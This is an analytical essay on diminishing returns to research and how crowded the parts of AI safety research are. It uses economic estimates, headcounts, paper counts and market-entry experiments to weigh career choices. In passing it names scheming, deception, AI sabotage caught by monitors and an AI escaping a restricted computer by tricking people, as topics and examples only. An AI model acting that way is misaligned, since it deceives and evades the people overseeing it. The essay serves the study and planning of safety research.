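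For the economy as a whole, switching to absolute gains makes even less difference. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) finds that productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages, and *Is Growth Additive?*, by Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, reports strong evidence of the same pattern in the United States. US research effort grew by about 4.3% a year over the period, so these constant gains came with ever more research, though some critics would take them to mean that research is as productive as ever. If effort grows exponentially while productivity rises by a constant amount each year, each doubling of effort adds about the same absolute amount, so η is about 1. This assumes that research drives productivity, but Clancy cites work that attributes part of the recent slowdown to other causes, such as people spending more on services and moving house less.

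In AI safety, the absolute gain that matters is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose each good idea removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Starting from a 20% risk, the first idea removes 2 percentage points, but after ten ideas the risk is about 7% and the next removes only 0.7 points. Absolute gains would then shrink even if proportional progress stayed steady, the opposite of what happened with chips. The objection is a good reason not to apply the 18-fold figure to safety research, but it doesn't show that returns to safety research fall slowly.

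### People working at the same time

Economists call duplicated research effort "stepping on toes". They usually assume that the flow of new knowledge is proportional to n^λ, where n is the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the flow. If λ is lower, one more researcher adds an amount proportional to n^(λ − 1), so η is 1 − λ.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and found an average λ of about 0.2. This corresponds to an η of 0.8, so doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of new knowledge by only 15%. They found some evidence of publication bias. λ tended to be higher in studies that counted research workers or used statistical techniques meant to isolate cause and effect, and lower in studies that covered only rich countries. The underlying studies describe research across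 whole economies, where duplication could be quite different from duplication in one small field.

Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on λ. They use 1 as their baseline, partly because they weight researchers by wages, which already allows for later recruits being less talented. They check their results with 0.75, which would make η only 0.25. They also expect duplication to be worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. That would raise η for a scenario that suddenly becomes popular, because newcomers arrive before anyone has worked out how to divide the problem.

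Evidence from individual firms suggests that returns fall somewhat more slowly. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) linked US firms' research to their patents over 45 years. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents, and by 2016 it could expect about 4.8% more. The implied η fell from 0.74 to 0.52, from above the break-even point to below it.

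Fort and colleagues caution that these estimates are not causal. A firm may spend more because it already has a promising idea, which would make extra spending look more productive than it is. Their method compares each firm with itself, so it can also miss duplication between firms. If two firms race to patent the same invention, the winner's extra spending brings it a patent, but the world gains little from the second team. For both reasons, η for a whole field is probably higher than 0.52.

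They present their results as evidence against Bloom and colleagues because patents per research dollar have risen since 1977. Asterisk adds that breakthrough patents per dollar, those that differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, have tripled. This is consistent with diminishing returns at any given time, because better tools can make all researchers more productive from one decade to the next while the thousandth researcher still adds less than the hundredth would have in the same year. Someone choosing between A and B this year needs the comparison within a single year.

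### Evidence from large scientific fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, asked whether scientific fields progress more slowly as they grow. Clancy reports that they found slower turnover among the most-cited papers in larger fields and interpreted this as a sign that the accepted body of work is becoming more fixed. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a personal essay by an immunologist, adds that their data covered 90 million papers and that it was harder for new work to become influential as fields published more. The immunologist sees the same pattern in immunology and thinks the volume of papers makes established ideas difficult to challenge.

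This supports diminishing returns but doesn't give a value for η. Citations record which papers get attention, and the same classics may stay at the top because they were right. Safety research is also far smaller than immunology. But if the cause is the number of papers people have to read, a small field could have the same problem once AI systems write many of its papers.

Medical research has a simpler measure of output, the number of new drugs, which avoids the objection about percentages. New drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, according to OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. Approvals per dollar then rose modestly, but each new drug had fewer eligible patients, so the count overstates the recovery. A field's productivity also doesn't always decline from the start. In Bloom and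 colleagues' data, some cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive afterward, which fits the idea that a young field first needs a critical mass of people.

Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* includes data on drug approvals, quality of life and experience curves, which relate the cost of making something to how much of it people have already made. These costs typically fall by a similar percentage each time total production doubles. Returns are therefore logarithmic if the benefit is measured as the percentage saved, but they fall faster if it is measured in dollars saved per unit, because each percentage cut applies to a smaller cost. The data support the general shape of the rule better than they support an η of exactly 1.

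### Estimates from philanthropists

Open Philanthropy's figure of 0.375 for GiveWell's charities is the lowest commonly quoted estimate, and it describes work that charities can repeat in new places. For its other grants, the organisation has said it tends to treat returns "as logarithmic by default", according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. Open Philanthropy cites Cotton-Barratt's model for this, so the default should not count as separate evidence.

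In a reply to that post, Cotton-Barratt still favoured the logarithmic model for important breakthroughs, but thought funders might face a different curve because there could be a lot of mediocre research to fund, especially if they advertise. A funder with a broad remit can also move to a neighbouring area when the best projects in one run out, which lowers η further.

Another figure comes from surveys of leaders in the effective altruism community. Someone who had worked at 80,000 Hours recalled in a forum discussion that a typical answer was that ten times the resources would produce about three times the impact. When η is below 1, total impact is proportional to n^(1 − η). The conversion is then

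10^(1 − η) = 3

1 − η = log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48

η ≈ 0.52

At 80,000 Hours, the same person had often assumed that tripling inputs, such as career advising calls, would double the output, which implies an η of 0.37. This assumption seemed roughly consistent with the organisation's data, though the data were limited evidence. Returns can also diminish at several stages. If tripling marketing doubles applicants, and tripling applicants would double career changes, then tripling marketing increases career changes by only about 55%, and η for the whole process is about 0.6.

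The survey figure is weaker evidence than the precise η of 0.52 suggests. It is one person's memory of other people's guesses, and another participant in the discussion doubted that returns fall so quickly, at least when resources only double. The figure is also consistent with logarithmic returns, if the community has so far achieved as much as its next 1.7 doublings would add. With logarithmic returns, the next person after tenfold growth would add a tenth of what they would add today, whereas an η of 0.52 implies about 30%. To tell these curves apart, a survey would need questions about at least two increases, such as twofold and tenfold.

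Michael Dickens argued in 2016 that work on existential risk showed no detectable diminishing returns, according to the EA Forum's topic page on *Diminishing returns*. The field was much smaller then, and its results were hard to measure, so a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

### AI systems as researchers

All these estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research. A 2025 post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two ways AI could change the value of a human researcher. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the work of AI systems, so the amount of useful research those systems do depends on the number of capable supervisors.

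Suppose AI raises total research on a problem tenfold. In the additive case, AI systems do nine times as much work as the existing researchers, and a newcomer adds one person's work to a field that is effectively ten times as crowded. In the multiplicative case, each researcher, including the newcomer, does the work of ten people by directing AI systems.

| η | Value of one more person if AI replaces researchers (before AI = 1) | Value of one more person if each directs ten researchers' worth of work (before AI = 1) |
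|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The same increase in research can therefore make another person less valuable or more valuable. Junior researchers probably lose value if their main contribution is running experiments that AI systems can also run, while people who can choose good questions and recognise mistaken answers are more likely to gain value. A newcomer may start out running experiments and develop that judgement later, but only if someone gives them the chance to learn while AI does the work juniors used to train on.

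Commenters on the post questioned how long supervision would remain the bottleneck. One expected the bottleneck to become whether labs could safely use their more capable models at all, and recommended working now on ways to oversee AI, because progress there would help with every other problem. The commenter also suggested working on areas that AI will be slow to accelerate, such as conceptual questions and policy. On that view, the value of one more researcher could fall quickly in one part of the field but not in another.

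AI help can also add less than it appears to. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people put in less effort when they have an AI assistant. If the assistant is unreliable and returns to work fall at an accelerating rate, making the assistant more capable can reduce total output until its capability passes a threshold. A researcher who stops checking results carefully could add less with AI systems than without them.

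AI labour also affects the choice between scenarios. Suppose AI systems can fully replace human researchers and do the work of 4,500 of them on each of A and B. A then has the equivalent of 5,000 researchers and B has 4,550, so A is hardly more crowded. Even with logarithmic returns, A's next researcher would do about 4.5 times as much good as B's, instead of half as much. If the AI labour were divided in proportion to each scenario's human researchers, B would keep its twofold advantage. The number of people could therefore become a poor measure of crowding, and anyone correcting for crowding would need to know where labs direct their computing power.

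Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models that decision for a lab that divides its computing power, or compute, between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. In the main scenario, safety research starts with 5% of the compute, and the rate at which the lab learns about safety is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

relative to its starting rate. Half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can learn by studying the models it has already released. The other half has square-root returns. Doubling the safety share raises the rate of learning by about a fifth, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, calculates that putting all the lab's compute into safety, twenty times the original share, raises it only 2.74-fold.

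Square-root returns correspond to an η of 0.5 for compute. Gan assumed this form rather than estimating it from data. Learning in the model also cuts the remaining danger by a percentage, so the absolute gains can fall faster than the square root suggests. The model has no variable for the number of human researchers, so it is most relevant to them in the additive case, where labs can use compute to run AI systems that do the same work. If people and compute are both necessary, a lab that devotes more compute to safety could make its next human researcher more valuable.

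### Measuring η for AI safety

The converted figures for research mostly lie between 0.5 and 1, which is too wide a range to tell whether the next person should join A or B. Better evidence could be gathered, and grantmakers may already have some of it. A funder that scores proposals by expected value per dollar can check how much it could spend in total if it halved its minimum score. If its spending would double, η is 1. If it would triple, η is about 0.63. This method assumes that the scores track real value, which the funder could test by rating the finished projects without looking at the original scores.

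Training programmes could estimate what one more fellowship place adds by comparing the later research of applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should be similar. Repeating the comparison as a subfield grows would show how quickly that value falls, provided that it accounts for better tools and for what the rejected applicants do instead. Programmes would need to record which scenarios their fellows work on, because the value could fall slowly in one part of the field and quickly in another.

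Labs could run the cleanest experiments on AI labour by giving similar safety teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and measuring a concrete outcome, such as the share of attempted sabotage that each team's monitoring system catches. Also varying the number of human supervisors would show whether AI systems replace people or make them more productive. Researchers would still have to estimate how much a better monitor lowers the probability of catastrophe, which depends partly on whether companies use it.

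## How crowded the different parts of AI safety are

Even if we knew η exactly, we would still need to know how many people already work on each scenario. Several recent counts cover AI safety as a whole or divide it by type of research, but almost none divide it by scenario. That makes it hard to replace the invented headcounts for A and B with real ones.

### People

In a count posted online in September 2025, one researcher estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one person's full-time work for a year), with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The same researcher estimated that in 2022 there were 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in other work. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated a total of about 400.

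For the 2025 count, the researcher listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, found mostly through web searches and an AI research tool, and used their websites to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. The count contains errors in both directions. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. An employee of a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI. A technical safety researcher in academia pointed out that the method counts only people at safety organisations, so it misses everyone who does similar work elsewhere, including at Chinese research institutes. The academic expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, and the researcher who made the count agreed that many contributors were missing.

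The total also depends on which company employees count as safety staff. The 2025 count includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. But it estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting models until their output improves, and that most of them are on the teams that prepare commercial models for release. Including them would nearly double the technical total, even though many would be doing the same work if nobody worried about catastrophe.

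There is no comparable count for 2026. A review of hiring in the field, written that April, could not find a reliable estimate. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated from AI companies' staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. The number of technical FTEs had been growing by about 21% a year. If that growth continued, the number would have reached nearly 800 by the end of 2026.

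Growth may well have been faster. The hiring review expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and if a quarter of them took full-time safety jobs, they would increase the 2025 total by about half in one year. Many of these fellows are junior, though, and the same review found that organisations struggle to hire experienced researchers who can supervise them. A subfield that is crowded for new graduates can therefore still need people who can lead a team.

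### Papers

Published research shows in more detail what people work on. In 2026, a group used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model identified 2,328 papers on AI safety. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. Three-quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

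In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) similarly analyzed 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to examine how rarely safety research deals with racial harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention it. The two studies' findings on growth match closely, with safety making up 6.1% and 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025, but their findings on topics differ more.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
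|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting such attacks) | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 (2%) | 19 (0.9%) |
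| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers in Silva's data and 60% in the other study. More than half of this gap arises because Silva classifies more papers as red-teaming and fewer as adversarial robustness. Those two topics together account for 25% of safety papers in both studies. With robustness included, the most popular topics make up 78% of safety papers in Silva's data and 73% in the other study. The remaining difference is mostly in interpretability.

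The choice of years and conferences probably explains some of the rest. The three-conference study includes 2026, which supplied 43% of its safety papers, so it gives more weight to new topics such as scheming. Silva leaves out 2026 but adds a fourth machine learning conference and conferences on language processing and on ethics. Silva also removed papers that treated safety only as a side issue, which cut the total from 3,172 to 2,182.

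A broader definition of safety changes the numbers much more. Roytburg and Miller count general robustness and the verification of AI systems as safety. Silva also examined 1,882 of the papers they labelled as safety, and Silva's first screening classified only 27% of them that way. It put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. Estimates of how crowded safety research is could therefore differ by a factor of almost four for the same set of papers.

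Both topic counts used DeepSeek language models to classify papers, so they may share some mistakes. Silva checked a sample of papers with a model from a different family, and the two models agreed on the broad topic group for 85% of them. That is accurate enough to show that interpretability is far larger than control. The counts for small categories are less certain, because a few misclassified papers could double them.

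In 2026 the three-conference study also found links to known safety organisations or funders for only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available, though it estimates that it missed about a tenth of the links. A count of safety organisations would therefore probably leave out the people behind most of the field's published research. If each of the other 804 papers took half a year of one person's time, they would represent about 400 FTEs, equal to two-thirds of the whole technical headcount for 2025.

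### Money and attention

A 2026 history of the field's research directions compared each direction's grants with its number of preprints (papers posted before formal publication). Interpretability had about $1 million in grants that named it as their purpose, and 37 times as many preprints as the field's average per grant dollar would predict. Scalable oversight and governance had fewer preprints than their grants would predict. Evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave, received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025.

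The figure for interpretability mostly reflects how the history counts money, rather than a shortage of it. AI companies pay for much of this research from their own budgets, which the comparison leaves out. It also excludes investment in start-ups, including $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Adding that one investment would take interpretability from 37 times the expected number of preprints to slightly fewer than expected, although not all of the money will go to safety because Goodfire's investors want a return.

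Other parts of the comparison are rough too. The history's preprints come from keyword searches, and some of the keywords also match unrelated work. Another $84 million in grants has no specific safety direction, and several government figures are announced budgets rather than money already spent. According to the history, the shape of the trends is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Even perfect figures for funding and number of researchers could rank subfields differently by how crowded they are. A subfield with many researchers and little funding may have plenty of good projects for a new donor but few for a new researcher. A researcher who used grant totals to find neglected work could end up in one of the most crowded subfields.

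### From methods to scenarios

Almost all these counts sort research by method or technical problem, but the correction requires the number of people working on each scenario. One method can serve several scenarios, as interpretability does. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of alignment audits, which check whether someone or something has tampered with a model's objectives. These audits help guard against both takeover by a misaligned system and a company leader who has secretly made a model loyal to themselves.

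The same problem affects organisations, because the 2025 headcount puts each one in a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff appear under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic and interpretability is only one of them. In the list of technical organisations, the category closest to a scenario is "lock-in risk" (the danger that AI makes a bad state of the world permanent), which has two people.

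Arb Research comes closer to linking methods with the problems they address. For example, it estimates that 10 to 50 FTEs work on unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, and lists the alignment problems that success would help with, such as the risk that an AI escapes from a restricted computer by tricking people. But the review deliberately leaves out misuse and policy, so even a complete version of this mapping would include little about seizures of power.

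Published papers are also a poor guide to some subfields, because a lot of safety research appears only as preprints, company reports or blog posts. The history of research directions found 3,813 safety preprints from 2025, while the three conferences accepted 744 safety papers that year. The two counts define safety differently, but much of the gap would probably remain if they used the same definition.

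Comparisons between AI control and interpretability depend heavily on whether we count papers or people. Interpretability has 73 times as many conference papers as control, but only 11 times as many people in the 2025 headcount. If returns are logarithmic and the two areas are equally important and tractable, one more researcher would appear to do 73 times as much good in control as in interpretability based on papers, but 11 times as much based on people. Even 11 is probably too high, because the headcount includes Anthropic's control team under interpretability. Nanda's view that interpretability attracts too many people may still be right, but the paper counts exaggerate how much more crowded it is than control.

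### Indirect work by academics

Academics who never mention catastrophe may still contribute to preventing one. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) tried to estimate how much. It started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and calculated the share of their work that was relevant to controlling very advanced systems as

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

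where C is the share of academic AI work that makes systems more capable, S is the share on the safety of present systems, CS is the fraction of capability work that also helps with present safety, and SL is the fraction of present safety work that will help with advanced AI.

Suppose, with invented values, that C is 90%, S and CS are both 5%, and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.95%, or about 855 of 90,000 academics. The post assumed that this work was 80% less effective than dedicated safety research, which would make it equivalent to the work of 171 dedicated safety researchers. A review of the safety research published in 2019 included about 110 researchers, so academia's indirect contribution would have been similar in size to theirs.

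The estimate is proportional to SL, the value safety researchers disagree about most. If only 1% of current safety work will help with advanced AI, the estimate falls from 171 to 17. One commenter thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else seldom help much with its central problems. They credited dedicated researchers with about 70% of the total value. If an 80% discount made the two groups' contributions equal, a 70–30 split would require a discount of about 91%.

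Another commenter compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. The comparison is useful because a neighbouring field can be large even when little of its work applies to the problem. The post's conclusion was that AI safety was still highly neglected relative to its importance.

Academics' indirect work probably helps with some scenarios more than others. Research on robust or understandable models is more likely to help prevent a misaligned takeover than a coup, while work by lawyers and political scientists may help more with coups. Counting only computer scientists would then overstate how crowded work on takeover is relative to work on seizures of power.

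### Counts by scenario

80,000 Hours provides the nearest thing to a headcount for a single scenario. It knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" trying to reduce the risk that AI concentrates power in very few hands, and even fewer who did so full time. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. It puts this problem in its highest priority category, along with the misaligned takeover described in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

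Even this count covers work on more than one danger. *New 80k problem profile* explains that some people mainly fear a company's chief executive taking over the world, while others fear a head of state doing so. Power could also shift gradually, without anyone seizing it. People often work on measures that help with only one of these dangers. If 40 people split evenly among the three, each danger would have about 13 people working on it, few enough that an extra person might still add more than the last one did.

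No comparable count exists for misaligned takeover. As a rough illustration, suppose that all 600 technical FTEs work on takeover and 40 people work specifically on seizures of power. Suppose also that takeover is five times as important, returns are logarithmic, and the two are equally tractable. The table shows the result under three definitions of who works on seizures of power.

| Who counts as working on seizures of power | People | How many times as crowded takeover is | Good done by the next person on seizures compared with takeover |
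|---|---|---|---|
| Only the specialists | 40 | 15 | 3 times as much |
| Also 100 auditors from the takeover group | 140 | 4.3 | 0.9 times as much |
| Also general work on limiting power, equivalent to 1,000 specialists | 1,140 | 0.5 | 0.1 times as much |

The third row allows for the courts, civil servants, academics and campaigners who already work to limit political power. 80,000 Hours says there are many of them, but very few focus on AI. The figure of 1,000 is made up. Someone who thinks AI would make ordinary checks on power useless would put it near zero.

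The answer falls from three times as much good to a tenth as much, although nobody has changed jobs and both scenarios are as important as before. Counting only specialists overstates the case for joining them if auditors already do much of the needed work. Counting all institutions that limit power understates that case if most of their work would not stop a small group with a vast AI workforce.

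In the second row, a newcomer could also become an auditor. If an hour of auditing helps each scenario as much as an hour of specialised work does, the next auditor does nearly twice as much good as the next person who works only on takeover, and slightly more than twice as much as the next person who works only on seizures of power. Working on a crowded method can therefore do more good than working on a neglected scenario when the method helps with several scenarios at once.

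A fairly inexpensive survey could collect the missing numbers by asking researchers how they would divide 100 points among the scenarios their work might help prevent. Organisations could answer for each team rather than for their whole staff. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might give too many points to whichever scenario is most fashionable or easiest to fund. The survey could also ask them to describe how their work would prevent each scenario, and have others score the descriptions without seeing the points. Comparing their scores with the original points would show how much the estimates depend on who makes them.

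## Why career decisions leave out the correction

Even if newcomers knew how many people worked on each scenario, they might not use the numbers. In the 2022 exchange about the value of a safety career, Taylor allowed for crowding only after a commenter raised it. Economists have used laboratory games to study how people respond to crowding. In these games, players decide at the same time whether to join a market that pays less as more of them enter.

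### Entry without communication

Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, tested groups of 20 people who could not talk to each other. In each round the players learned the market's capacity, c, and then chose privately whether to enter. Sundali and Seale (2004), in *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions*, used the same payoffs in a later version:

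payoff for staying out = 1

payoff for entering = 1 + 2 × (c − e)

where e is the number of entrants. If c is 11 and 11 people enter, everyone gets 1, and a twelfth entrant would get −1. The game is in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain by changing only their own choice, when either c or c − 1 people enter.

The 1995 groups came close to equilibrium quickly, although the capacity kept changing. The number of entrants differed from equilibrium by an average of 2.1 in the first ten rounds, 0.8 in the next ten, and less than one after that. In *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, Rapoport, Seale and Winter let players choose between two markets, which is more like choosing a research topic. They again found remarkable coordination in the totals.

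So people can respond to crowding without anyone directing them, at least when they know the capacity, see the result at once and can try again dozens of times. People may choose a research field only two or three times in their lives, and they learn years later how each choice turned out.

Not knowing the capacity may matter less than the lack of practice. In *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, Seale and Olson (2001) found that uncertain capacity and differences between players did little harm to coordination. Coordination became difficult when they added "legitimation", where early entrants make a new market more accepted and so more rewarding for others. A scenario with only a handful of researchers may be similar, since the first few people can make later ones more productive.

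The total number of entrants can also look stable while individuals keep changing their minds. In *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, Duffy and Hopkins (2004) ran a game for 100 rounds at a fixed capacity to see whether each player would settle into always entering or always staying out. Players who knew only their own payoffs began to do so near the end. Telling them how many people had entered, and what entrants earned, made little difference. They settled much sooner when they could see each other player's choices. Players in the laboratory could switch without penalty, but a researcher who switches fields may lose years of training. A list of who is moving where might therefore help newcomers more than a headcount.

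Players in these games leave out the crowding correction even when they coordinate perfectly. With a capacity of 8, seven or eight players enter at equilibrium, and the group's total payoff is 34 or 20 respectively. The total would be highest, at 52, with four entrants. A fifth entrant would gain 6 but reduce the other four entrants' payoffs by 2 each, so the total would fall by 2. Players enter because of the average payoff per entrant and ignore how their own entry changes the total. A researcher who joins a topic because people there are doing well makes the same mistake.

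### When success depends on skill

In 1999, Camerer and Lovallo changed the game so that an entrant's payoff depended on rank. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) describes and repeats their design. Each of 12 to 16 players starts a round with $10. If the capacity is c, the c best-ranked entrants share $50 and every other entrant loses $10. Ranks are random in twelve rounds and depend on puzzles or a trivia quiz in the other twelve. Players take the test after making all their entry decisions. For some sessions, the invitation says that earnings will depend on skill, so people who think they are skilled can choose to sign up.

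The table shows entrants' average combined profit per round.

| Study and recruitment | Random ranks | Ranks based on skill |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, invitation mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| Danková and Servátka, ordinary invitation | $25.21 | $23.75 |
| Danková and Servátka, invitation mentioned skill | $33.33 | $28.54 |

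Each entrant beyond the capacity lowers the combined profit by $10. In the original study, ranking by skill therefore attracted about one extra entrant per round when players had received an ordinary invitation, and nearly three when they had selected themselves. Players also forecast how many people would enter, and from these forecasts Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the extra entry came mainly from overconfidence, rather than from underestimating the number of rivals. Players expected many others to enter but thought they would outperform them, forgetting that the others had also volunteered because they felt skilled. They called this reference group neglect. If newcomers to AI safety think this way, more accurate headcounts won't change their choices much.

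Danková and Servátka replicated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women, whereas six of the eight original sessions included only men. They found no clear difference between the two kinds of round, though the effect appeared weakly when they left out two sessions. Self-selection reduced entry, mainly because women who had signed up for a sports and current events quiz entered less often, in line with their lower scores. They also found no sign of overconfident entry in a second experiment with an addition task. Excess entry therefore occurs in some groups and tasks, and we can't assume it of everyone who enters a competitive field.

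There are other explanations even where it does happen. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, even if they don't overrate themselves, although their experiment also found reference group neglect. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes a 2007 study by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered industries that looked easy to compete in and too few entered those that looked hard.

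This last result may be the most relevant to choosing a research topic. A subfield with good tutorials and quick early results looks easy, so newcomers may overestimate how well they will do compared with the others it attracts. They may also avoid working on a scenario that has no textbook, even though everyone else would find it just as hard. But players who stayed out of the market in these games were guaranteed $10, while a researcher who avoids one subfield usually enters another. Overconfidence distorts that choice only if it is stronger for one subfield, such as interpretability, than for the other, such as control.

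### Competition for credit

Researchers also want publications, mentors and jobs, and it isn't obvious whether these rewards draw them into crowded topics or away from them. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, begins with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released when things burned. Chemists had abandoned the theory by 1804, but thirty years earlier almost every chemist in Europe had favoured it. If they had all worked on the theory that seemed best supported, nobody would have developed its rival.

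Kitcher's solution is for scientists to be a little selfish. According to the forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, scientists who want credit choose neglected but plausible hypotheses more often than those who only want the truth, because pioneers get more recognition. Michael Strevens's 2003 paper on the priority rule, whose abstract is on PhilArchive, discusses a stronger form of competition, in which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit however close the others were. Under that rule, a scientist who starts late on a problem many others are working on has little to gain.

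In the running example, suppose the credit available for each scenario is proportional to its importance, and everyone working on a scenario expects an equal share of its credit. If researchers move to wherever the share is larger, about 458 end up on A and 92 on B. This is the best split under logarithmic returns, and they reach it without thinking about crowding.

According to *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, grants, prizes and prestige help scientists divide their effort among different approaches without anyone planning it. They divide it well only if joining a topic reduces everyone's share of the rewards as fast as it reduces the value of their work. Mentors, employers, reviewers who understand a paper and colleagues who cite it cluster where many people already work, so rewards may fall more slowly than that. If doubling the number of people cut each person's reward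 by 29% instead of half, selfish researchers would settle at about 529 on A and 21 on B. The actual split of 500 and 50 would be stable if each doubling cut rewards by 38%.

Economists who model innovation are less optimistic than Kitcher. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that competition puts too many resources into the areas with the highest returns. They argue that this happens because nobody owns an unsolved problem, so nobody can charge for access to it. New entrants take some of their expected gains from rivals, like the fifth player in the market game, and add to the costs of duplicated work and of moving between problems. They also ignore the value of leaving a good problem open until next year, when someone may have more time for it.

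In the extreme case, all this research is worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves. People keep crowding into a better problem until each expects to gain no more from it than from the worst one, so competition eliminates the extra value. In a related model by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, firms race toward easy projects and can't capture the full value of their inventions, according to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution (2017).

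Part of the argument about over-entry applies less well to AI safety. Leaving a good problem for later does little harm when it can wait, but a problem that people need to solve before dangerous systems arrive may not be able to wait. The other parts of the argument, about duplicating work and taking credit from rivals, don't depend on timing in this way. Kitcher's argument is more awkward for the field, because many people join it more to prevent a catastrophe than to gain recognition. If they all work on whichever scenario they think most important, they behave like the truth-seeking chemists and may crowd together more than selfish researchers would. These are general models of science and industry, though, and they don't measure what safety researchers want.

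### Advice that reaches everyone at once

People choosing a career in AI safety often read the same websites and forum posts, so advice that is right for any one of them can be wrong if they all follow it. In the example, B is the better choice for the next researcher, and an adviser could truthfully recommend it. But if 300 readers follow the recommendation, B grows to 350 people while A stays at 500. Under logarithmic returns, the last of the 300 does less than a third as much good as they would have done on A. The best split would put about 142 of the 850 people on B, so only about 92 of the 300 should have gone there.

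An adviser could avoid this by saying how many more people B needs, or by telling roughly three in ten readers to choose it. Individual readers can't correct for it because they can't see how many others are about to follow the same advice. The harm depends on how many readers change their plans because of the advice, and most of them would probably also have considered several sources and their own abilities.

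Asking people what they intend to do may not help. Sundali and Seale let players announce their plans before entering. When announcements were free, players announced they would enter 69% of the time, but only 60% of those players entered. When players had to pay a small fine for breaking a promise, 98% kept it. The fine made players' forecasts of entry more accurate, but coordination was already good without announcements and did not clearly improve. For career advisers, the nearest equivalent to a promise with a fine is an accepted job offer, which is a better guide to a topic's future size than a forum post about someone's plans.

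Headcounts lag behind the field's growth. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a hiring review from April 2026, still cited a 2023 estimate, although the field had nearly tripled by September 2025.

An old count does little harm if every part of the field grows at the same rate. But suppose A grows by 25% a year and B doubles every year. After two years, A has about 780 people and B has 200, so A is only about four times as crowded. The next researcher would then do about 28% more good on A, but anyone using the old count would still choose B. Students need to look even further ahead, because they may train for several years before they start.

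### Training programmes

New researchers usually enter the field through fellowships, which are short mentored programmes. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who did not plan to do research. Yet in a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for. Clay spent about 30 hours on the subject and reported only medium confidence in most of the conclusions.

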